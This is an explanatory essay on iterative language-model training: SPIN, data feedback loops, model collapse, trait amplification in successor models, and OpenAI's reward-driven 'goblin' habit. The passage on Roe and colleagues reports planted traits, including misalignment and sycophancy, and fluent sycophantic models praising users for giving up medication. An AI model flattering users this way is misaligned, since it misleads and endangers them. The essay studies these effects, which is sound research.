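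This is the DPO loss with the reference answer always preferred and the model's own answer always rejected, so nobody has to rank answers. The parameter λ controls how much the model changes. The trained copy then writes the rejected answers for the next round.

Training stops when the model matches the data. At that point its answers come from the same distribution as the references, so the pair (y, y′) is as likely as the pair (y′, y). A change that shifts the quantity inside σ by u for one ordering shifts it by −u for the other. Because −log σ is a convex function,

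½[−log σ(u) − log σ(−u)] ≥ log 2

and the model already achieves log 2 by staying as it is. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse: as long as the model differs from the data, there is some λ for which changing lowers the loss.

If each round's training were perfect, the next model would be

pₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ pₜ(y | x) · [p_data(y | x)/pₜ(y | x)]^(1/λ)

Suppose "Great question!" opens 10% of the reference answers but 30% of the model's. With λ = 1, the model's rate falls to 10% in one round. With λ = 5, it falls to about 25% and approaches 10% over many rounds. With λ = 0.1, which the researchers used for most of their training, the phrase would almost disappear, and the next round would overshoot even further in the other direction. By this formula, repeated rounds converge only if λ is above 0.5. Real training takes small steps and stops well before the minimum, which presumably prevents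 these swings.

### Scores by round

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been fine-tuned for one epoch on about 200,000 conversations from the UltraChat collection. They drew 50,000 prompts from the same conversations and ran four rounds of SPIN. The table gives the average score on six standard tests and separate scores for two of them, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). It also gives the score on MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers out of ten.

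| | Average of six tests | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| Round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| Round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| Round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
| Round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |
| One more ordinary epoch instead | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | – |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for over three-quarters of the total gain. Scores on two of the other four tests fell slightly.

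Another epoch of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat made the model worse, so SPIN got something from the data that further imitation did not. But the comparison is uneven, because over four rounds SPIN trained the model on each reference answer 14 times, nearly as often as InstructGPT's supervised models were trained on each demonstration. Each round lasted two epochs, and from the second round on, each reference answer appeared in two pairs because the researchers also kept the previous round's rejected answers.

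In a fairer test, the model kept training on the first round's pairs for more epochs. Its score rose mostly in the first two epochs and never reached the second round's score, so fresh answers from the improved model seem to matter. Once a model has stopped making the mistakes in its old answers, it can learn little more from them.

The gains shrank from 2.66 points in the first round to 0.19 in the fourth, which the researchers take as evidence that the model had reached its limit. But they had cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Both adjustments limit how much the model changes, so the shrinking gains are weaker evidence of a limit than they seem.

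Several rounds may not be necessary either. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one round of SPIN for one epoch on the base version of Mistral, without fine-tuning it first. Their model scored 7.04 on MT-Bench, while Chen and colleagues reached 6.78 after three rounds. Shen and colleagues also tried three epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, which scored 6.77. Comparisons between papers are rough because judges and settings differ, but most of SPIN's advantage on this test could come from starting with a weaker fine-tuned model.

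### Who wrote the reference answers

The reference answers that Chen and colleagues describe as human-annotated come from UltraChat, whose creators generated the dialogues with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. The experiment therefore trained one model to match the output of another.

One published example is a question about how economic growth in the English town of Horsham compares with that of nearby towns. The reference answer contains a disclaimer about lacking the latest data and a recommendation to use official sources. No human annotator would describe themselves as lacking the latest data. After three rounds, the SPIN model opened with a similar disclaimer but then, without the caution that should go with it, gave precise growth forecasts that it attributed to a 2019 report.

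### The ceiling and later versions

At best, SPIN produces a model whose answers are indistinguishable from the references. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this fixed target limits performance. Ordinary fine-tuning has the same target, but SPIN also pushes the model away from its own typical answers. Those answers contain no new information about what users want. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by showing that SPIN is a form of imitation learning, which cannot improve a model without limit.

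Matching the data exactly would not be desirable, because a model trained on a single reference answer per prompt would then recite every answer. After three rounds, the SPIN model's published answers were still far from verbatim copies of the references.

Later researchers have mostly tried to make SPIN more stable. *SPACE* (2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) both argue that as the model's answers approach the references, the loss becomes constant, so it no longer favors any model over another and training has no fixed direction. This is exactly true when the two answers in a pair are identical. When only their distributions match, the inequality above shows that the average loss still rises if the model changes. But with one sampled pair per prompt, a model can lower its training loss by learning accidental differences between the two answers, which could cause the same instability.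 *SPACE* uses a loss that handles reference answers and model answers separately. This makes convergence more reliable, but the model still converges to the same data distribution.

*FormulaSPIN* (2026) uses the method to train models that write spreadsheet formulas, and its gains levelled off in much the same way. On one of its tests, the share of formulas that exactly matched the reference rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four iterations, then stayed between 68.9% and 69.2%.

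Developers need information from outside the original dataset to raise the ceiling. Chen and colleagues tried this by training their final SPIN model with DPO on about 62,000 new pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4. Its average score rose from 63.16 to 64.05, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 54.90 to 60.07. Chen and colleagues also suggest letting the target change over time, but leave that for future work.

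### Human examples in a growing pool

SPIN uses the model's answers only as examples of what to avoid. When developers instead add a model's output to the training data as examples to imitate, the model's errors can build up from round to round.

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how much dataset biases can build up over repeated training rounds. They start with n₀ human examples and train a model on them. In each later round, people contribute m new examples, the latest model labels or completes k more, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. After i rounds, the pool contains nᵢ = n₀ + i(m + k) examples.

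The theorem concerns any measurable trait φ, such as the share of answers that are toxic. It assumes that a model's output shows the trait about as often as its training data do, with an average gap of at most δ. Taori and Hashimoto call δ the calibration error, and they assume that it does not increase as the dataset grows. After t rounds, the gap between the human data and the model's output is then at most

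(1 + Σᵢ (k/nᵢ) · Πⱼ (nⱼ − m)/nⱼ) δ ≤ ((m + k)/m) δ

where i runs from 1 to t and j from i + 1 to t.

The proof follows the pool from one round to the next. Let bₜ be the gap between the human data and the pool at round t. The old examples have a gap of bₜ₋₁, the new human examples have none on average, and the new model examples have at most bₜ₋₁ + δ. Averaging them in proportion to their numbers gives

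bₜ ≤ ((nₜ − m)/nₜ) · bₜ₋₁ + (k/nₜ) · δ

and the model trained on this pool can add another δ. If people write half of the new examples, the total gap never exceeds 2δ. If they write a fifth, it never exceeds 5δ, however many rounds follow.

### When nobody adds new human data

A developer who keeps returning to one set of demonstrations has m = 0. The simplified bound is then useless because it divides by zero. But only the last step of the proof divides by m. The earlier steps, and the theorem's assumptions, work equally well with m = 0. Every factor in the product becomes 1, leaving

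(1 + Σᵢ k/(n₀ + ik)) δ

This result follows from the theorem, but Taori and Hashimoto do not state it. The sum grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The table shows the bound, in multiples of δ, for a pool that starts with 10,000 human examples and gains 10,000 examples per round. The last row applies the same reasoning to a developer who discards all earlier data and trains each model only on its predecessor's output.

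| Training data | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of new examples human | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| A tenth of new examples human | 2.7 | 4.1 | 10 |
| No new human examples | 3.0 | 5.2 | None |
| Earlier data discarded | 11 | 101 | None |

Keeping the original human examples accounts for most of the reduction in the bound. By the hundredth round they make up only 1% of the pool, yet the bound is about a twentieth of what it would be without any earlier data. Adding a few new human examples to each round lowers the bound little further over this period, but it stops the bound from growing indefinitely.

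These figures are upper limits, and actual drift may be much smaller. The proof behind them also makes the simplifying assumption that each round's training set is a fresh sample from the mixture of human and model text, whereas a developer with a fixed set reuses the same human examples every round. Taori and Hashimoto expect the difference to be small for large datasets. With only a few thousand demonstrations, however, chance patterns in the sample could persist through every round.

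The bound is also loose when δ is large. One experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. The first model labelled 90% of them female, so δ was about 20 percentage points. Because four-fifths of new labels came from the model, the theorem's upper limit on the gap was 5δ, or 100 points, which no gap could exceed anyway. The model's share of female labels reached 97% after 16 rounds. For activities with mostly male labels, its labels shifted towards male instead.

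### Matching the data and limiting drift

Whether δ is small depends partly on how the model chooses its output. Always picking the most likely option exaggerates whatever is most common. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs that could equally show a doctor or a nurse, from a dataset where two-thirds of such people are nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label calls everyone a nurse, and its labels make the next dataset more lopsided. Picking "nurse" two-thirds of the time instead would keep the proportions the same.

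The researchers tested this on text with GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. They split sentences from web pages in half and trained the model to write the second half. The first training set had 20,000 examples. Each round added 5,000 more, of which the model completed 4,000. One version generated the completions with nucleus sampling, which ignores the least likely tokens, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most probable completion.

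After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per completion had risen from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The researchers counted quotation marks because repetitive completions were often full of them. The beam search figure exceeded the theorem's bound, probably because none of the later models was guaranteed to have a small calibration error. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search.

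The researchers then deliberately overfitted the model by training it for five epochs instead of one, with ten times the learning rate. Training loss fell from 3.5 to 0.4, while perplexity on held-out text (e raised to the average loss per token) worsened from 32 to 599. But after 13 rounds of beam search, the overfitted model produced an average of 0.8 quotation marks instead of 5.7, and its toxicity also behaved much more as it did with sampling.

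An ordinary model often spreads probability over many possible endings for a sentence. If it always picks the most likely one, it repeats the same few patterns. An overfitted model gives high probability to specific endings it learned from particular examples, and these differ between prompts. Always picking the most likely ending therefore produces about as much variety across prompts as the data contains. The model's output adds less distortion to the training pool, so the next model has less to amplify.

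To test for copying, the researchers measured the share of 5-grams (runs of five consecutive words or word pieces) in the model's output that also appeared in the training data. The share was 25% for the overfitted model, compared with 11% for the ordinary model with beam search and 2% with sampling. They conclude that the overfitted model was not simply returning memorised text. That conclusion is reasonable for complete sentences, but the model's overlap with the training data was more than twice the ordinary model's, and exact matching misses paraphrases.

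Repeated passes may therefore reduce drift in later rounds, a benefit that neither validation loss nor human ratings would show. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of the extra epochs from that of the higher learning rate. Some of the output was also poor, including one completion that repeated that the Mavericks win until it reached the length limit. Sampling gave slightly better stability without overfitting.

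### Keeping or replacing the original data

Research on model collapse, in which each model trains on earlier models' output and the models get worse until they are useless, also supports keeping the human data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of small language models on children's stories. In one version, they replaced the previous training set with each model's stories. In the other, they added the new stories to the original data and all the earlier output. The loss on held-out stories rose steadily with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this experiment, too, shows the value of the original data and not of human writing in particular.

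Accumulating data also makes the dataset larger, which could explain the benefit. To check, the researchers trained models only on the latest model's output, increasing the amount each round to match the size of the accumulated dataset. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a result for linear regression. Each round uses T examples with d features, and the labels contain random noise with variance σ². The expected error of the nth model is

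n · σ²d/(T − d − 1) if new data replace the old

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1) if data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, while the bound for m = 0 has no limit. Neither calculation adds new human data after the start, but they describe different kinds of error. The nth batch of labels makes up 1/n of the data when it arrives, so its errors affect the model with a weight of 1/n. Random errors partly cancel, and their variances add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n². If every batch had the same error in the same direction, the total would instead grow as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is the sum behind the 3.0 and 5.2 in the table. Keeping the original data therefore controls random errors very well, but a consistent bias, such as one from a decoding method that always favours the most common phrase, can keep growing slowly.

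In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, models trained with accumulation, which keeps the original data, still generated both men and women but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. Their test error also rose slowly. Unusual answers in a set of demonstrations might disappear in the same way while the most common ones survive.

A training loop without any original data can lose all variety. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes a theoretical result for language models in which all the probability eventually settles on one outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. If 60% of annotators gave one answer to a moral question and 40% gave another, chance would determine which answer remained, with a 60% probability that it was the majority's.

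Developers can also keep the human share of the data constant instead of letting it shrink as the pool grows. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, analyse a loop in which the same real dataset supplies a fixed share α of each round's training data. Their bound on the error includes a drift term proportional to

(1 − (1 − α)ⁱ)/α

after i rounds. With α = 10%, this factor is 6.5 after ten rounds and never exceeds 10. As α approaches zero, it approaches i, so drift can grow with every round. At 0.3%, which is about the share of OpenAssistant conversations and similar human-written answers in Olmo 3 Instruct's mixture, it would be 9.9 after ten rounds, almost as if there were no anchor. The comparison is loose, because most of that mixture came from other models and not from earlier versions of Olmo, and every new Olmo model also starts from pretraining on a great deal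 of human text.

As the pool grows, a developer has to repeat the human demonstrations more often to keep their share constant. For 10,000 demonstrations to make up 10% of a million examples, each has to appear ten times, which brings back the risks of repeating one part of a mixture. Fu and colleagues also find that more synthetic data helps each model generalise from its mixed training set, even as it increases drift between rounds. The best amount of synthetic data rises as the real dataset gets smaller.

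These results mostly concern a single model and its successors, but developers often train on other companies' output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study networks of models that each keep their own real data and also train on one another's output. If synthetic data have a low enough weight, the network returns to equilibrium after small disturbances. But training on shared output tends to make the models more alike, even when their real data differ. A company that keeps its own demonstrations may therefore prevent its model from collapsing but still find it becoming more like other companies' models.

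### The original biases remain

All of these guarantees concern how close a model stays to the original data, so a model that meets them will still be biased if those data are. In the GPT-2 experiment, 23% of the original sentences were toxic, but only 14.5% of the first model's completions were. A perfectly calibrated model would have produced more toxic completions. Taori and Hashimoto also cite earlier research in which 67% of cooking pictures in a dataset had female labels and a model raised the figure to 84%. Better calibration would bring it back to 67%, which may not be what a developer wants.

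If InstructGPT's 40 annotators all preferred long answers, reusing their demonstrations in every training round would stop later models from exaggerating that preference, but also from losing it. New demonstrations from the same 40 people would limit drift further but would not remove the preference.

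## How traits pass from one model generation to the next

Reusing the same human demonstrations in every training round keeps each model close to the annotators' habits. A model that learns only from its predecessor's answers lacks this constraint, so a quirk introduced by a few dozen examples could in principle grow with each generation. In the most direct test so far, such quirks usually didn't grow, but a fondness for goblins in OpenAI's models kept growing from one release to the next.

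### Planting a trait and copying it

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave language models seven traits and tracked the traits through chains of successor models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The traits were misalignment, misanthropy, sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), and pessimism about Nvidia stock. Models wrote all the seed examples, so the chains began with artificial personalities rather than the habits of human annotators.

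The researchers first fine-tuned an initial model on the seed examples. This model answered open-ended questions, mostly about personal dilemmas, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on its answers. That copy then wrote the training data for the next one, and so on, so each generation influenced the next only through its answers.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's responses to 12 test prompts from 1 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. If s is the average trait score, a run counts as amplification when

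s(model after round j) − s(seeded model) ≥ 15, for some round j ≥ 4

A trait that rises by ten points, or that rises early and then falls back, does not count.

Besides supervised fine-tuning on chat answers, the researchers tried DPO and fine-tuning on free-form documents. The documents were meant to imitate model-written web pages that enter pretraining data. For each method, they ran some chains in which every round continued from the previous model instead of restarting from the initial one.

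| Training method | Each round starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, chat answers | Initial model | Mostly persistence or decay |
| Supervised, chat answers | Previous model | No reliable growth |
| Supervised, documents | Initial model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Supervised, documents | Previous model | No clear amplification |
| DPO | Initial model | Almost no growth |
| DPO | Previous model | Reliable growth for some traits |

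### Imitation rarely amplifies a trait

The few cases of amplification under supervised fine-tuning were fragile. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the lucky trait grew stronger with 24 seed examples when each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth round. Two extra examples of a trait should not make it weaker, so the difference was probably due to chance.

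Chance matters a lot in samples this small. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share among n sampled answers has a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), which is 9 percentage points for 30 answers and 1.6 for 1,000. A small difference in the data can also change a successor sharply. In one case, raising the number of seed examples from 14 to 16 increased the hopelessness score from just above 5 to above 40, and two more examples raised it above 80. When each round used 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level. With enough seed examples, it could last for at least 20 rounds.

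Roe and colleagues then repeated supervised runs that had amplified a trait, keeping the settings but letting the random choices in sampling and training vary. When the repeats started from the same seeded model, 43 of 170 showed amplification again, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When the researchers also retrained the seeded model, only one of 170 repeats showed amplification. This second result makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because the retrained model often failed to pick up the trait and so had nothing to amplify.

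The document runs were similar. Misalignment and bliss grew in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model when each round used 30 documents, but persisted or faded when each round used 50. Some of these cases recurred with other batch sizes and learning rates, so not all of them were accidental.

### Preference training can accumulate

According to the formula for preference optimisation given earlier, a habit that appears in 10% of answers rises to 45% if it has a reward advantage of r/β = 2. Suppose the developer then trains again with the same reward. If the original model is still the reference, the result is still 45%, because the formula depends only on the reference and the reward. But if the new model becomes the reference, its odds are multiplied by e² again. The habit reaches 86% after the second round and 98% after the third. After t rounds of this kind,

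pₜ(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(t · r(y)/β)

which is the same as dividing β by t. Three rounds with β = 0.1 allow as much change as one round with β = 0.033. The penalty in each round limits the distance from the previous model, but nothing limits the total distance from the first.

In the DPO experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. When each round continued from the previous model, which also served as the reference, the lucky and bliss traits climbed steadily, in some runs to an extreme. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. When each round restarted from the initial model, scores mostly stayed level. The one exception was with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores grew but stopped growing after the second round.

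The example with a constant reward only partly explains these results, because the preference in the experiment changed every round. It favoured whatever distinguished the latest model from the initial one. With perfect training, the formula for self-play fine-tuning carries over to this case as

p_new(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · [p_latest(y)/p_initial(y)]^(1/β)

Suppose 10% of the initial model's answers show a trait and 15% of the latest model's do. The latest model's odds of showing the trait are then 1.59 times higher. With β = 0.1, the formula raises that factor to the tenth power, which gives about 100, so even a model that restarted from 10% would show the trait in 92% of its answers.

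Restarted models did not do this, probably because each round was so short. Most rounds used 40 to 160 pairs, once each in batches of two, which makes 20 to 80 updates. A restarted model changes only through those updates, while a model that continues training also keeps its progress from earlier rounds. Restarting might therefore give less protection if each round were much longer.

Continuing from the previous model is not by itself enough to cause growth. In *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, the researchers report that supervised fine-tuning did not reproduce this growth even without restarts. They also doubt that developers would use restarts as a defence, since restarts would prevent improvements from building up over rounds.

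### The cost in coherence

When a trait was amplified, the model's answers usually got worse. The supervised lucky model ended up replying with strings of emojis such as clovers and sparkles. Hopeless models repeated apologies or single words, and a misaligned document model wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues regard this loss of coherence as a partial safeguard because a developer would notice such a model before releasing it.

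The safeguard was weaker under continual DPO, where coherence scores often stayed high even though sentences became much shorter. It also failed for some sycophantic models trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which remained fluent while praising users for plans such as giving up their medication. This is worrying because users may well reward flattery, so a developer who relies on their ratings could miss the problem.

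These experiments used extreme seed examples, and all the data in later rounds came from models. According to the LessWrong summary, the researchers chose these conditions because they had seen no amplification in more realistic ones. That makes the finding that traits rarely grew under imitation more convincing. But the datasets were tiny compared with those used to train commercial models, and 12 test prompts per trait give only a rough measure.

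### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that did grow in commercial models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" became 52% more frequent. The model was using these creatures in metaphors. The habit grew again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated in an optional personality called "Nerdy". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins. The word was therefore about

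(66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. But OpenAI also encouraged this personality with a reward during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, that reward tended to be higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem. The habit therefore came from a reward signal rather than human demonstrations.

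OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers, but creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's answers then reinforced the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Some of its answers went into the supervised fine-tuning data, which made the model still more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well.

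OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

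GPT-5.5's goblins are good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. They don't show how much the reused answers contributed, because GPT-5.5 may also have trained with the faulty reward. To find out, OpenAI would have to train one model with the reward but not the reused answers, and another with the reused answers but not the reward, and it reports no such comparison.

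### Iterated learning

Cognitive scientists studied chains of this kind long before language models existed. In iterated learning, each learner learns from the previous learner's output. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analysed learners who share a prior, the probability P(h) they give to each hypothesis h before seeing any data. A hypothesis might be a language or a way of answering questions. Each learner sees data d, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, samples a hypothesis from the updated probabilities P(h | d), and produces data for the next learner.

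If the current learner's hypothesis follows the prior, its data follow the distribution P(d) that the prior implies. The probability that the next learner picks h is then

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = P(h)

so the prior reproduces itself. Griffiths and Kalish show that the chain converges to this distribution whatever the first learner saw, as long as it cannot get permanently stuck on one hypothesis. The original data influence the chain once, while the prior influences it in every generation.

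Suppose an assistant can be either formal or chatty, and the learners' prior gives chatty a probability of 70%. Human demonstrations made the first model formal. Each model passes one answer to the next, and 10% of the time that answer doesn't match the model's own tone. The second model has a 28% chance of being chatty, and the third 45%. The chance is 65% after five generations and 70% after ten, when the demonstrations have almost no influence. If each model passes on more answers, the chance rises more slowly but still settles at 70%.

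Learners that always choose the most likely hypothesis can exaggerate the prior. If 35% of answers have the wrong tone, a single formal answer is too weak to overcome a prior that favors chattiness, and every model becomes chatty. If only 10% do, each model adopts the tone of the answer it learns from, and over a long chain half the models are formal and half are chatty. The outcome depends on the quality of the data as well as on the prior.

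Chains of small neural networks can behave similarly. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik on quantifiers, which are words such as "some" and "most". Individual networks had a bias towards monotone quantifiers. "Some" is monotone because "some apples are red" stays true if more apples turn red. The researchers started with random quantifiers and ran the chain for 300 generations of ten networks each. The quantifiers became almost completely monotone across many settings for the number of epochs and the number of examples passed on.

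Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, applied the idea to language models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, they fine-tuned the same base model for three epochs on 50,000 passages written by the previous generation's model. The chain began with passages of ordinary text. Rare and irregular features disappeared first. The share of regular verb forms in a test set rose from 62% to 87%. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

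The researchers also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31. When they started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, the score began at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. The two chains finished close together despite their different starting points, as the theory predicts. Guo and colleagues describe the link to iterated learning as a correspondence rather than an exact equivalence, because fine-tuning is not known to follow Bayes' rule.

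On this account, iterated learning amplifies or preserves the tendencies that learners start with. The restarted models in Roe and colleagues' study all started with the tendencies of the initial model, which had no planted trait. The theory therefore predicts that the trait will fade, quickly if each model passes on few answers and slowly if it passes on many, which is roughly what Roe and colleagues found. The same prediction would apply to an annotator's habit if it were absent from the base model and no later training favoured it.

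### How selection makes a trait grow

Selection did favour goblins. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adds a stage to iterated learning in which feedback or a task rules out some hypotheses before a model passes on its answers. The paper proves that, under idealised conditions, the chain settles on a hypothesis that the prior favours among those that remain. Developers select in this way whenever they reward, rank or filter a model's answers.

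Even weak selection can make a rare trait common if it continues over many generations. Suppose a filter keeps 55% of the answers that mention a goblin and 45% of the others, and each new model copies the surviving answers faithfully. The odds that an answer mentions a goblin then grow by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22, in every generation. If 10% of answers mention a goblin at the start, 45% do after ten generations, 86% after 20 and 98% after 30. This happens even if every generation is trained from the same initial model, because the filtered answers carry the change forward. The supervised experiments had no such filter, which may be why traits rarely grew in them.

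The habit's growth also depends on how well each model copies the previous one. If copying reduces the odds of the habit by more than about 18% per generation, the habit fades despite the filter. A common word such as "goblin" should be much easier to copy than a whole personality, so even a slight preference for it could outweigh the copying losses.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the effect of filtering depended on how passages were selected. Keeping a random 70% of each generation's passages made no clear difference to the final structure score (0.33, compared with 0.31 without a filter). Keeping the 70% that another model judged clearest and most useful gave a final score of 0.48. That filter also slowed the loss of irregular verbs but did not stop it.

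Imitation can undo changes caused by a reward. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) studied models that communicate to complete a task. When the models trained only for success at the task, they began to use words in ways that people would not understand. The researchers trained a copy of each model on the task for a while, then had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. Repeating this preserved normal language better and improved performance on the task. Lu and colleagues think brief imitation passes on consistent patterns and leaves out inconsistent ones. It would not filter out a simple, consistent habit such as mentioning goblins.

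A fixed set of human demonstrations could limit how far a trait spreads over generations. In the filter example, suppose 10% of human answers contain the habit. If human answers make up a tenth of every generation's training data, the habit levels off at 54% instead of approaching 100%. If they make up half, it levels off at 12%. Roe and colleagues similarly suggest alternating continual DPO with supervised fine-tuning on a fixed, curated dataset, but they have not yet tested this.
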